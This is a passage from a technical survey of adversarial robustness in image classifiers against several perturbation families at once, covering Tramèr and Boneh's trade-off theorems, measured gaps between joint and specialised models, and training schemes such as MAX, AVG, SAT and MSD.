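| l_infinity | 2 | 0.04 |

As d grows, the weak features become harder to reverse for p below 2 and easier for p above 2. Tramèr and Boneh therefore extend Theorem 1 to other pairs of dual norms, l_p and l_q with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2, such as l_4/3 and l_4. They also cite earlier proofs of related trade-offs, one for dual norms in linear classifiers and one for l_infinity and l_2 on data from two concentric spheres.

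Theorem 1 also requires radii large enough for a complete reversal. With an l_1 radius of 0.9, the attacker could not push x_0 past zero, and the classifier that reads x_0 would keep 97.7% accuracy against both families.

Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 11 covers a more interesting case, with an l_infinity radius of 1.5η and an l_1 radius of 3. With d = 10,000, α = 2 and p_0 = 0.977 again, the l_infinity radius is 0.03. They use the classifier

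$$g(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(3\operatorname{sign}(x_0)+0.02\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i\Big)$$

For an input with label +1 whose strong feature is correct, the first term is 3 and the second has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, so the total is 7 on average. The l_infinity attack lowers the second term by 6, which leaves a total of 1 on average. The l_1 attack can push x_0 past zero, which also lowers the total by 6. It then has less than 2 of its budget left, and using that on the weak features lowers the total by at most another 0.04.

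The classifier withstands both attacks on about 67% of inputs, and Tramèr and Boneh prove a union accuracy of at least 65%. It works because it uses only the sign of x_0, which caps the damage an l_1 attacker can do through that feature. No linear classifier can exceed 50% at these radii, and an attacker who blends the two families can limit any classifier to 50%. Even so, a moderate change in the radii can raise the best possible union accuracy from 50% to at least 65% on the same kind of data.

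### Theorem 2: l_infinity noise against rotation and translation

For spatial attacks, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a two-dimensional grid and draw x_0 from a Gaussian with mean y and variance 1/α². The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them has no effect, and a rotation or translation matters only because it moves x_0. They therefore treat a small rotation or translation as a swap that sends x_0 to one of N positions. Translations of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

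A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring those positions and summing the other weak features, but then the l_infinity attack defeats it. If it relies on x_0 instead, it resists the l_infinity attack and fails when the strong feature moves. Theorem 2 states that, for every classifier,

$$\tfrac12\big(R_\infty(f)+R_{RT}(f)\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12-O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

where RT stands for rotation and translation.

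The proof again gives attacked inputs from opposite classes matching distributions, though only approximately. The spatial attacker has to make the strong feature look as if it belonged to the wrong class, using only values already in the image. Weak features vary by about 1 in either direction, so for an input with label +1, several of the 49 candidates will be close to −1. The attacker swaps a suitable one into the place of x_0, and the real x_0 ends up among the other features. One unusual value among N is hard to detect, and the statistical distance between the attacked inputs and the other class's pattern shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The rest of the argument is the same as for Theorem 1. (The last line of the published proof has a minus sign where the argument needs a plus, but the theorem itself is consistent with the argument.)

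Tramèr and Boneh also estimate the limit for α = 2, N = 49 and d of at least 200. One classifier has an error below 10% against the l_infinity attack, and a different one does against the spatial attack, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%. They estimate this bound numerically from 100,000 samples. Because it is a little better than guessing, they call these families only nearly exclusive.

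In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) later proved another quantitative trade-off between spatial and pixel-wise robustness. Their first proposition concerns l_infinity perturbations of at most 4/√d, which equals 2η when α = 2. They also proposed training on gradually harder perturbations of both kinds to improve both types of robustness at once. They evidently think current networks have not reached the best trade-off available.

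### What the theorems leave open about real images

Tramèr and Boneh caution that the distributions in their proofs are much simpler than real data and need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize that current networks learn superficial statistics of images, and that these statistics behave like the features in those distributions.

The proof of Theorem 1 requires attacked inputs from opposite classes to be indistinguishable. Ordinary photographs do not meet this condition at the usual radii, since a person can still tell a frog from a truck after someone adds faint noise or recolours four pixels. Images must therefore contain some information that survives both changes, but whether a classifier can be trained to use it is an open question.

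A small change to the artificial problem removes the conflict. Suppose that three features, not just one, carry the value of x_0, so that their sum is 3 or −3. An l_1 attack of radius 2 can reduce a sum of 3 to 1, and an l_infinity attack of radius 0.04 can reduce it to 2.88. Neither attack changes the sign of the sum, so a simple classifier that uses the sign keeps an accuracy of p_0 against the union. Anything important in a photograph usually covers many pixels, so this version is at least as plausible as one with a single decisive pixel.

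Trained networks provide some indirect evidence. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) compared the directions of l_1, l_2 and l_infinity perturbations on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained one ResNet-18 normally and another with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. In the TRADES network, all three kinds of perturbation were concentrated in a much smaller space, spanned by 250 of 3,072 directions. The researchers attribute this to a flatter decision boundary.

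If the three attacks exploit the same few directions, one defence may be able to cover them all. Shared directions would not establish that features robust to all three attacks exist, however, and the l_infinity-trained networks described earlier still failed badly against l_1 attacks.

### The measured gap between joint and separate models

To test for a trade-off on real data, Tramèr and Boneh trained a separate network on each family and used its robust accuracy as the target for that family. Without a trade-off, a single network could match all of these targets, so the "optimal" average robust accuracy is their mean and the "optimal" union accuracy is the lowest of them.

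On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used the wide ResNet of Madry and colleagues, with radii of 4/255 for l_infinity and 2000/255 for l_1, which are half and about two-thirds of the usual values. The spatial attack, on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, allowed translations of three pixels and rotations of 30 degrees in either direction. It came from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), in which Engstrom, Tran and colleagues found that gradient-based methods do not reliably find the worst rotation or translation. Tramèr and Boneh therefore tested the networks by enumerating the small rotations and translations.

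They trained each joint network on the most damaging attack for each image and tested it on 1,000 images. The table gives percentages.

| Dataset | Families | Union, joint model | Union, optimal | Average, joint model | Average, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l_infinity and l_1 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | l_infinity and spatial | 65.7 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| MNIST | l_infinity and spatial | 83.8 | 91.4 | 87.6 | 93.0 |

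(The optimal values in the middle row follow from the accuracies of the two separate networks, 71.0% against l_infinity and about 82.6% against spatial attacks.)

The joint networks fall short in every comparison, by 5.1 to 7.6 points in union accuracy. This is a much milder conflict than in Theorem 1, where a single classifier could do no better than guess. (Training on l_1, l_2 and l_infinity together on MNIST went much worse, partly because of gradient masking.)

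The union target assumes the largest possible overlap between the images that resist each attack, so imperfect overlap could explain some of the shortfall in union accuracy. Average accuracy does not depend on overlap, and it still falls short by 4.4 to 5.4 points, so the joint networks lose robustness to the individual families. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 65.7% against l_infinity attacks and from 66.2% to 62.5% against l_1 attacks. On MNIST, adding the l_infinity attack lowered accuracy against spatial attacks by 9.0 points, while adding the spatial attack lowered accuracy against l_infinity attacks by only 1.8 points.

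With 1,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of plus or minus two or three points. A single five-point gap would be fairly weak evidence, but three gaps in the same direction are more convincing.

Of the 625 test images that the joint CIFAR-10 network classified correctly under l_1 attack, it also classified a surprisingly high 611 correctly under l_infinity attack. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that, for most images, their networks resist either all the families or none, and that some images may be easier to classify robustly. The network therefore does not seem to rely on one of two mutually exclusive sets of features.

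The figures given earlier for the usual CIFAR-10 radii imply a similar gap. Croce and Hein's single-norm networks would put the optimal union accuracy at 48.1%, and Jiang and Singh's jointly trained network reached 40.5%. The comparison is rough because the training settings came from different papers. For spatial attacks, *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that the best joint training method fell short of specialised networks in every setting except one, where the attacker applied both kinds of change to the same image.

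### Perfect accuracy in training

Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% training accuracy, so they had enough capacity to fit the training set, and the shortfall appeared on new images. Tramèr and Boneh take this as a sign that training on several families widens the gap between training and test robust accuracy. They suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they did not learn features robust to both attacks.

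Perfect training accuracy is compatible with two explanations. Useful shared features may exist, but 50,000 training images are too few for the network to learn them. Or no such features may exist, as in Theorem 1, and a flexible network can memorise its training set anyway. In the artificial problem with d = 10,000, two random inputs are about 141 apart in the l_2 norm, while neither attack can move an input by more than about 4. The perturbed versions of different training inputs are therefore far from overlapping, so a large enough network could classify them all correctly while doing no better than chance on new ones.

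In a footnote, Tramèr and Boneh point to a weakness in adversarial training itself, which missed a fairly simple solution on CIFAR-10. Rotating or shifting an image leaves black pixels at its edges. A program could look for these pixels and pass the image to the spatially trained network if it finds them, or to the l_infinity-trained network if it does not. They estimate that this would reach the optimal average accuracy of 76.8%, while the network they trained on the average of both attacks reached only 73.0%.

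Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, used the same idea to build a defence that identifies the type of perturbation and then applies a model specialised for it. They report that it beat earlier adversarial training defences by more than 5% against the union of l_1, l_2 and l_infinity attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This approach could not work in Theorem 1's problem, because there an l_infinity attack on one class and an l_1 attack on the other produce the same inputs. If the result holds up against attackers who target the whole system, attacks on real images do not overlap in this way.

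### Later evidence on conflict and sample size

Training on one family can reduce robustness to another. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* that training against elastic deformation transferred poorly to other attacks and sometimes made a network more vulnerable to them.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, took a CIFAR-10 network already robust to l_infinity attacks, trained it for three epochs on one attack at a time, and recorded the change in robust accuracy against every attack in the comparison. Training on l_p attacks improved robustness to most of the others, such as fog and blur, but training on most of those attacks reduced l_p robustness. The changes summed to a net loss of 35.5 percentage points over all pairs of training and test attacks.

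Wang and colleagues explain the losses by how far the weights move. Suppose a network trains on one family and then on a second, and let Δθ be the change in its weights during the second stage. Their approximate condition for the average loss over the two families not to rise is

$$\|\Delta\theta\|<\frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

Here R_avg is the average adversarial loss, ψ is the angle between its gradient and the second family's gradient, and the curvature λ_max measures how quickly the gradient can change. If ψ is below 90 degrees, a short step that lowers the second family's loss also lowers the average loss, but a long step can overshoot and raise it. This explains how a network can lose robustness to one attack while gaining robustness to another. It is only a local condition on training and does not limit what the best possible network could achieve.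 The starting network had also been trained on l_infinity attacks, so it had more l_p robustness to lose than robustness of other kinds.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, study generalisation more directly, using a simplified two-layer transformer and artificial images made of patches. One patch carries a signal μ that depends on the class, and the others contain Gaussian noise. They prove that adversarial training can fit the training set almost perfectly and still give a low robust error on new data. This requires the perturbation to be small enough relative to the signal, and the number of training examples multiplied by the squared signal-to-noise ratio to be large enough. Once an l_2 attack's radius reaches the length of μ, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

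This result is relevant to the 100% training accuracy because it shows that a network can memorise its training set and still be robust on new images. But Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to other norms by converting each radius into an l_2 radius up to √d times larger, which discards the geometry that matters for two families. For Theorem 11, an l_2 ball needs a radius of 3 to contain the l_infinity ball of radius 0.03. An l_2 attack of size √5, or about 2.24, can already remove all information about the label from Tramèr and Boneh's inputs, so a guarantee over the larger ball is impossible, even though one classifier can withstand both original families on about 67% of inputs. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a related danger, that a classifier robust over too large a ball may ignore changes that alter the correct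 label.

Zhang and colleagues also trained transformers with l_1, l_2 and l_infinity attacks together. On MNIST they varied the training set from 1,000 to 6,000 images and the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.4 to 2. On CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 to 10,000 images and ratios from 0.4 to 10. Robust accuracy was lower than with a single norm, but both robust and clean accuracy rose with more data and a higher signal-to-noise ratio.

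The MNIST radii make this a weaker test of resistance to several families than it appears. Relative to the signal, the radii were 1 for l_1, 0.05 for l_2 and 0.05/30 for l_infinity. With 784 values per image, an l_infinity perturbation of that size has an l_2 size of at most 0.047, so the l_2 ball already contains every allowed l_infinity perturbation.

The experiments make it more plausible that a shortage of data causes part of the loss in joint training. They show little beyond that, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare the joint model with models trained separately for each norm as the training set grew. If the gap between the joint and separate models closed with more data, the main obstacle would be sample size. A constant gap would suggest a real conflict between the families or a persistent weakness in the training method.

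## Training from scratch against several attacks

A joint model may do worse than separate ones either because no better solution exists for the data or because training fails to find it. The four main training schemes are MAX, AVG, SAT and MSD. All four keep the usual adversarial training loop, but they differ in how they attack each batch and which perturbed images they train on.

### MAX, AVG and SAT

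Tramèr and Boneh introduced MAX and AVG in 2019. Suppose there are n families, and attack k returns a perturbation δ_k from family k. For each batch, MAX takes three steps:

1. Run all n attacks on every image.
2. Compute the loss on each of the n perturbed copies, and keep the copy with the highest loss.
3. Update the weights on the copies kept.

Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{k=1,\dots,n}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_k),y\big)\Big]$$

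MAX would solve exactly the min-max problem over the union if every attack found the worst perturbation in its own family. Real attacks often miss it, and the result of MAX training depends on how far each one falls short. A weak l_1 attack produces a lower loss than the other attacks even on images that a better l_1 attack would make the network misclassify. The network then trains on too few l_1 examples and stays vulnerable to l_1 perturbations.

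AVG runs the same n attacks but updates the weights on all n copies of every image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_k),y\big)\Big]$$

This objective corresponds to average robust accuracy, so it can improve while union accuracy gets worse. Suppose an update lowers the loss on an easy family by 0.3 and raises the loss on a hard family by 0.2. The average loss falls by 0.05, even though the network is now less robust to the family it already handled worst. AVG also takes more memory, because each image enters the update n times. Tramèr and Boneh had to halve the batch size for their wide ResNet.

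*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) introduced the third scheme, stochastic adversarial training (SAT). For each batch, SAT picks one of the n attacks at random, runs only that attack, and updates the weights on the perturbed images. Madaan and colleagues conjecture that a network must be trained on every family but not on all of them at once, and that the random order keeps it from overfitting to one attack. E-AT applies the same idea to only l_1 and l_infinity attacks.

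SAT picks each attack with probability 1/n, so its expected update equals the AVG update. It therefore optimizes the same objective as AVG with less computation and more noise and, like AVG, tends to undertrain the classifier against the hardest family.

### A faster l_1 attack

All these schemes need an l_1 attack that works in a few steps, and ordinary PGD does not. If the loss has gradient g, a small step v raises it by about g·v. Among steps of a fixed l_1 length, the one that raises the loss most changes only the entry where g is largest in absolute value. Each PGD step therefore changes only one colour value of one pixel.

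CIFAR-10 input values run from 0 to 1, so changing one value adds at most 1 to the l_1 norm of a perturbation. An attacker therefore has to change at least twelve values to reach the edge of an l_1 ball of radius 12. Ten steps, a common number for l_infinity training, are too few if each step changes only one value.

Tramèr and Boneh's Sparse l_1 Descent attack (SLIDE) spreads each step over many values:

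$$e_i=\begin{cases}\operatorname{sign}(g_i)&\text{if }|g_i|\ge P_q(|g|)\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \delta\leftarrow\Pi_{B_1(\epsilon_1)}\Big(\delta+\gamma\,\frac{e}{\|e\|_1}\Big)$$

P_q(|g|) is the q-th percentile of the gradient's absolute values, and γ is the step's l_1 length. At q = 99%, a step on CIFAR-10 changes about 31 of the 3,072 input values, each by γ/31. SLIDE also skips any input value already at 0 or 1 if the gradient would push it past that limit.

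For a gradient of (0.9, −0.8, 0.1, 0.05) and γ = 0.4, the plain step is (0.4, 0, 0, 0), with a linear gain of 0.36. SLIDE, using the top half of the entries by magnitude, takes the step (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0), which gains 0.34. This is slightly less for one step, but SLIDE changes two values at once, and on a real image it changes dozens or hundreds.

In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, SLIDE clearly outperformed both plain steepest descent and an earlier l_1 attack based on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, and it was competitive with EAD, a slower optimisation attack. Tramèr and Boneh still needed 20 steps of SLIDE in training, compared with 10 steps for the l_infinity attack. They also had to draw q at random between 80% and 99.5% for each attack, because a network trained with a fixed q overfitted to it and was not robust in general.

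Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, used a similar attack that changes a random number of values, between 5 and 20, at each step. Even so, a CIFAR-10 network they trained on this attack alone had 69.1% accuracy against it but only 8.4% against the gradient-free Pointwise Attack. Croce and Hein's l_1-trained network had 59.5% accuracy under stronger attacks, which suggests that the training attack, not the norm, caused the low accuracy.

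### MSD

Maini and colleagues objected that the separate attacks in MAX and AVG are short-sighted. Each one searches its own ball and makes no use of the rest of the union. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single perturbation and considers every norm at every step:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. For each norm, take the steepest step from δ and project the result onto that norm's ball.
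4. Compute the loss at each of these candidates, and make the best one the new δ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the weights on x + δ.

In symbols, with v_p for the steepest step in norm p,

$$\delta_p^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{B_p(\epsilon_p)}\big(\delta^{(t)}+v_p\big),\qquad \delta^{(t+1)}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_p^{(t+1)}),y\big)$$

As with MAX, the outer objective is the worst loss over the union of the balls. Every candidate lies in at least one ball, so the final perturbation does too.

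For example, suppose an image has only two values, the gradient is (3, 1), and the step sizes are 0.1 for l_infinity, 0.15 for l_2 and 0.3 for l_1. The l_infinity step adds 0.1 to both values because both gradient components are positive. The l_2 step multiplies the gradient by 0.15/√10 to give it length 0.15. The l_1 step adds 0.3 to the first value, which has the larger gradient component, and leaves the second unchanged.

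| Norm | Steepest step | Linear gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | (0.1, 0.1) | 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.40 |
| l_2 | (0.142, 0.047) | 0.15 × √10 = 0.47 |
| l_1 | (0.3, 0) | 3 × 0.3 = 0.90 |

The l_1 step gains the most, as long as all three candidates lie inside their balls. The result depends heavily on the step sizes. With a step size of 0.25, the l_infinity step would gain 1.0, more than either of the others.

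In general, the three gains are α_∞‖g‖_1, α_2‖g‖_2 and α_1‖g‖_∞, where α_p is the step size for norm p. Maini and colleagues used step sizes of 0.003, 0.02 and 1.0, respectively, on CIFAR-10. With these sizes and an l_1 step that changes only one value, the l_infinity step has the largest gain if the gradient's l_1 norm is more than 333 times its largest absolute entry. MSD therefore chooses l_infinity when the gradient is spread across many values and l_1 when a few values dominate.

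The l_2 step never has the largest linear gain at those step sizes. Because ‖g‖_2² is at most ‖g‖_1‖g‖_∞, its gain is at most

$$\frac{\alpha_2}{\sqrt{\alpha_\infty\alpha_1}}=\frac{0.02}{\sqrt{0.003\times1.0}}\approx0.37$$

times the geometric mean of the other two. An l_2 candidate can still win later through the projections or the curvature of the loss. But MSD on CIFAR-10 probably trains mostly on l_1 and l_infinity steps, which fits Croce and Hein's observation that the l_2 attack is almost never the most damaging of the three.

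### What the projection does

MSD projects each candidate back onto its own ball before comparing the losses. As in ordinary PGD, the l_infinity projection clips each change and the l_2 projection scales down the whole perturbation. The l_1 projection subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. The amount is chosen so that the remaining sizes add up to ε. For example, with an l_1 radius of 0.35, (0.4, 0.1) becomes (0.325, 0.025).

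Suppose the radii in the two-value example are 0.2 for l_infinity, 0.25 for l_2 and 0.35 for l_1, and the gradient stays at (3, 1). MSD starts its second step from (0.3, 0), where the gain is already 0.9. The l_infinity candidate is (0.4, 0.1), which clips to (0.2, 0.1) and reduces the gain to 0.7. The l_2 candidate shrinks to about (0.249, 0.027), with a gain of 0.77. The l_1 candidate stops at (0.35, 0), with a gain of 1.05, so MSD selects it again.

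Changing norms can thus undo some of the progress already made. On CIFAR-10 with steps of 0.003, one l_infinity step from zero has an l_1 size of up to 9.2 and an l_2 size of up to 0.17, which is inside both balls. After four such steps in the same direction, the perturbation is outside both. MSD chooses the best immediate step, so its early choices may commit it to a norm that would not have given the strongest attack in the end.

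MSD also needs a steepest step and a projection for each attack family, and rotations have neither in a form that fits this loop. MAX, AVG and SAT, by contrast, work with any attack that returns a perturbed image.

### Counting the passes

A forward pass computes the network's output, and a backward pass computes a gradient. Suppose each attack takes T steps. The counts below are for one batch, including the weight update, and the last column gives the counts for three attack families and T = 10.

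| Scheme | Forward passes | Backward passes | n = 3, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | nT + n + 1 | nT + 1 | 34 forward, 31 backward |
| AVG | nT + n | nT + n | 33 forward, 33 backward |
| MSD | (n + 1)T + 1 | T + 1 | 41 forward, 11 backward |
| SAT | T + 1 | T + 1 | 11 forward, 11 backward |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so MSD should need about two-thirds of the computation of MAX, and SAT about one-third. Actual training times depend on the number of steps and the implementation. Madaan and colleagues measured nearly the same time for MSD as for MAX.

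The compute needed for MAX and AVG grows in proportion to the number of families. Tramèr and Boneh noted that avoiding this would require an efficient search over the whole union, which they expected to be hard for sets that overlap as little as the l_1 and l_infinity balls.

### The 2020 comparison

Maini and colleagues compared MAX, AVG and MSD on two datasets. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 for 50 epochs with radii of 0.03 for l_infinity, 0.5 for l_2 and 12 for l_1. For MNIST, they trained a four-layer convolutional network with radii of 0.3, 2.0 and 10, respectively. They tested on 1,000 images with fifteen attacks, some of which use no gradients, and ran nearly all of them with ten random restarts.

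| Dataset | Scheme | Clean | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MAX | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | AVG | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |
| MNIST | MAX | 98.6 | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| MNIST | AVG | 99.1 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| MNIST | MSD | 98.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |

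MSD has the highest union accuracy on both datasets, by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.3 on MNIST. With 1,000 test images, the MNIST lead is far too large to be due to chance, and the CIFAR-10 lead is also fairly convincing.

Whether MAX or AVG is weaker against l_1 attacks depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the MAX network is much weaker than the AVG network (39.4% vs. 54.0% accuracy), even though MAX is supposed to concentrate on the most damaging attack. One would expect this if the l_1 attack was seldom the most damaging one during training. On MNIST, the AVG network is the weaker one.

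Maini and colleagues also varied the step sizes on MNIST. Only 10% of the MAX configurations exceeded 40% union accuracy, and AVG was even more sensitive. About 40% of the MSD configurations exceeded 50%. Nearly all the networks stayed above 50% against gradient-based attacks alone, so a single gradient-free attack revealed most of the failures, which is a sign of gradient masking.

MAX and AVG needed manual adjustments to training to reach their best results. On MNIST, AVG was trained with an l_1 radius of 12 instead of 10. MAX was given extra l_1 restarts and stopped after four epochs because it was drifting towards l_infinity robustness. On CIFAR-10, both schemes were trained with an l_2 radius of 0.3 and tested at 0.5. Changing the relative step sizes could correct an imbalance in MSD, but did not help with MAX or AVG.

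This sensitivity makes it hard to say how much of MSD's lead comes from the scheme itself. Tramèr and Boneh found MAX slightly ahead of AVG in union accuracy in all four comparisons, and Madaan and colleagues found it ahead on all three datasets. Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result is the exception, which suggests that their MAX network was weaker than the method allows. A later like-for-like comparison found MAX and MSD about equal in union accuracy.

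Maini and colleagues also compared MSD with Tramèr and Boneh's published results, using Tramèr and Boneh's radii, which were smaller on CIFAR-10 and the same on MNIST. MSD had 63.2% union accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 61.1% for MAX, and 65.2% on MNIST, compared with 52.4%. They ran these tests without restarts because they believed Tramèr and Boneh had done the same. But Tramèr and Boneh report using 40 restarts for their gradient-based attacks on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. Since Maini and colleagues found that up to ten restarts lower accuracy by 5 to 10 points, the two-point lead on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that MSD is better than MAX.

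### Learning how much weight each attack gets

MAX puts all the weight on one attack and AVG divides it equally. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, proposed a compromise, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 as *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*. They give attack i a weight w_i and let the attacker choose the weights along with the perturbations:

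$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{w,\{\delta_i\}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iL\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_i),y\big)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(w_i-\frac1n\Big)^2\Big]$$

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The second term penalises unequal weights, and γ (unrelated to the step length in SLIDE) sets how strongly. As γ approaches zero the scheme becomes MAX, and as γ grows it becomes AVG. With two attacks and losses L_1 and L_2, the best weight for attack 1 is

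$$w_1=\frac12+\frac{L_1-L_2}{2\gamma}$$

cut off at 0 and 1. If the losses are 2.0 and 1.0, then γ = 4 gives weights of 0.625 and 0.375, while any γ up to 1 gives 1 and 0. In training, the program does not solve for the weights exactly. It takes several gradient steps on the weights and the perturbations together, and then updates the network.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on MNIST with l_infinity perturbations of radius 0.2 and l_2 perturbations of radius 2. Against the stronger of the two attacks on each image, a fully connected network had 73.4% accuracy with learned weights and 72.2% with equal ones. LeNet, a small convolutional network, had 84.8% with learned weights, 84.3% with equal ones and 84.1% when trained on l_2 attacks alone.

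The paper's second idea helped more. It is a term that rewards the attacker for using perturbations whose gradients point in different directions. Adding it raised the fully connected network to 74.1% with equal weights and 74.3% with learned ones, so learning the weights added only 0.2 points. The evidence is thin because it covers only two small networks on an easy dataset. The comparison also leaves out MAX, so it doesn't show whether soft weights improve on choosing the single worst attack.

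A defender who doesn't know in advance which attack family will be hardest could use the weights to find out during training. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues raised the l_2 radius in training from 0.2 to 5.6, the weight on the l_2 attack grew with it.

### Learning noise and penalising inconsistency

Madaan and colleagues built a larger method on top of SAT. A second network, the generator, receives a clean image and some random numbers and produces noise for that image. An attack would choose the noise that does the most harm, but the generator learns noise that makes the classifier more robust when it trains on it. Each batch goes through these steps:

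1. Draw one attack at random and run it on the images, as in SAT.
2. Let the generator add noise to the clean images, and project the result onto the ball of the chosen attack.
3. Make a temporary copy of the classifier and update it on the noisy images.
4. Measure the temporary classifier's loss on the attacked images, and adjust the generator to lower that loss.
5. Generate new noisy images, and update the real classifier on the attacked images together with a consistency penalty.

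The consistency penalty compares the class probabilities that the classifier gives for the clean, attacked and noisy versions of an image:

$$L_{ac}=\tfrac13\big(D_{KL}(p^{clean}\|M)+D_{KL}(p^{adv}\|M)+D_{KL}(p^{aug}\|M)\big)$$

Here M is the mean of the three sets of probabilities, and D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The penalty is zero when the classifier gives all three versions the same probabilities.

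Madaan and colleagues compared the method with the other schemes on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels). They used a Wide ResNet 28-10 for the first two datasets and a ResNet-50 for Tiny-ImageNet, and averaged three runs. The l_infinity and l_2 radii were 8/255 and about 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a smaller 4/255 and 80/255 on Tiny-ImageNet. The l_1 radius was about 7.8 on all three datasets. The table gives union accuracy in percent.

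| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity attacks only | 25.6 | 8.1 | 29.4 |
| AVG | 34.1 | 20.4 | 23.6 |
| SAT | 35.0 | 26.2 | not reported |
| MAX | 39.7 | 28.8 | 29.8 |
| MSD | 42.7 | 34.1 | 29.4 |
| Learned noise with consistency | 41.4 | 34.2 | 28.1 |

The abstract's claim that the method significantly outperforms the baselines is true of average robust accuracy, where it reaches 57.2% on CIFAR-10 against 54.1% for MAX, and 57.4% on SVHN against 45.9% for AVG. In union accuracy, it trails MSD on CIFAR-10, ties with it on SVHN, and trails both MAX and MSD on Tiny-ImageNet. Its clearest advantage over MAX and MSD is that it took about half as long to train.

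The Tiny-ImageNet column provides little evidence about joint training. A network trained on l_infinity attacks alone already reaches 29.4%, so the other two families hardly matter at those radii, and AVG scores almost six points lower because it also trains on them.

SAT and AVG have similar union accuracy on CIFAR-10, as their shared objective would suggest, but SAT is well ahead on SVHN. Most of the full method's gain in union accuracy over SAT comes from the consistency penalty. On CIFAR-10, the penalty with random noise raised union accuracy from 35.0% to 40.6%, and learning the noise added another 0.8 points. On SVHN, the penalty added 4.9 points and learning the noise added 3.1. The penalty also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 80.3%, and learning the noise restored 1.4 points.

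Madaan and colleagues then combined the method with a semi-supervised technique that uses extra unlabelled images. This raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.4% to 47.2% and clean accuracy from 81.7% to 88.7%, but training took roughly nine times as long. The gain is larger than the difference between MAX and MSD in the same experiments, and it supports the view that a shortage of data limits joint training.

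### Schemes from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work still draws the attack at random. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) draws one norm for each batch and attacks with APGD, but varies the optimizer, which earlier work held fixed. It considers the standard SGD and AdamW and the newer Muon. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty on weight statistics to RAMP and claims the best union accuracy at two sets of radii. In one set, the l_2 ball contains the l_infinity ball.

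Wang, Wei and colleagues, whose 2025 work on conflicts between attacks appeared earlier, consider 21 attacks at once. They use bandit optimisation because MAX or AVG would need to run all 21 attacks on every batch. Bandit methods choose repeatedly among several options and learn from the results. The goal is similar to that of the learned weights, but picking one attack at a time can take less computation than weighting all of them.

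### Analysis by synthesis

A defender can also avoid joint adversarial training altogether, as Lukas Schott and colleagues did in 2018 with analysis by synthesis, a classifier for MNIST. For each digit, it has a separate variational autoencoder, a generative model that has learned to produce images of that digit. To classify an image, the system searches each model for the output closest to the input, then chooses the digit whose model fits best. A few stray dots do not make a 3 much easier to reproduce as an 8, so the design should resist many kinds of small change without training on any of them.

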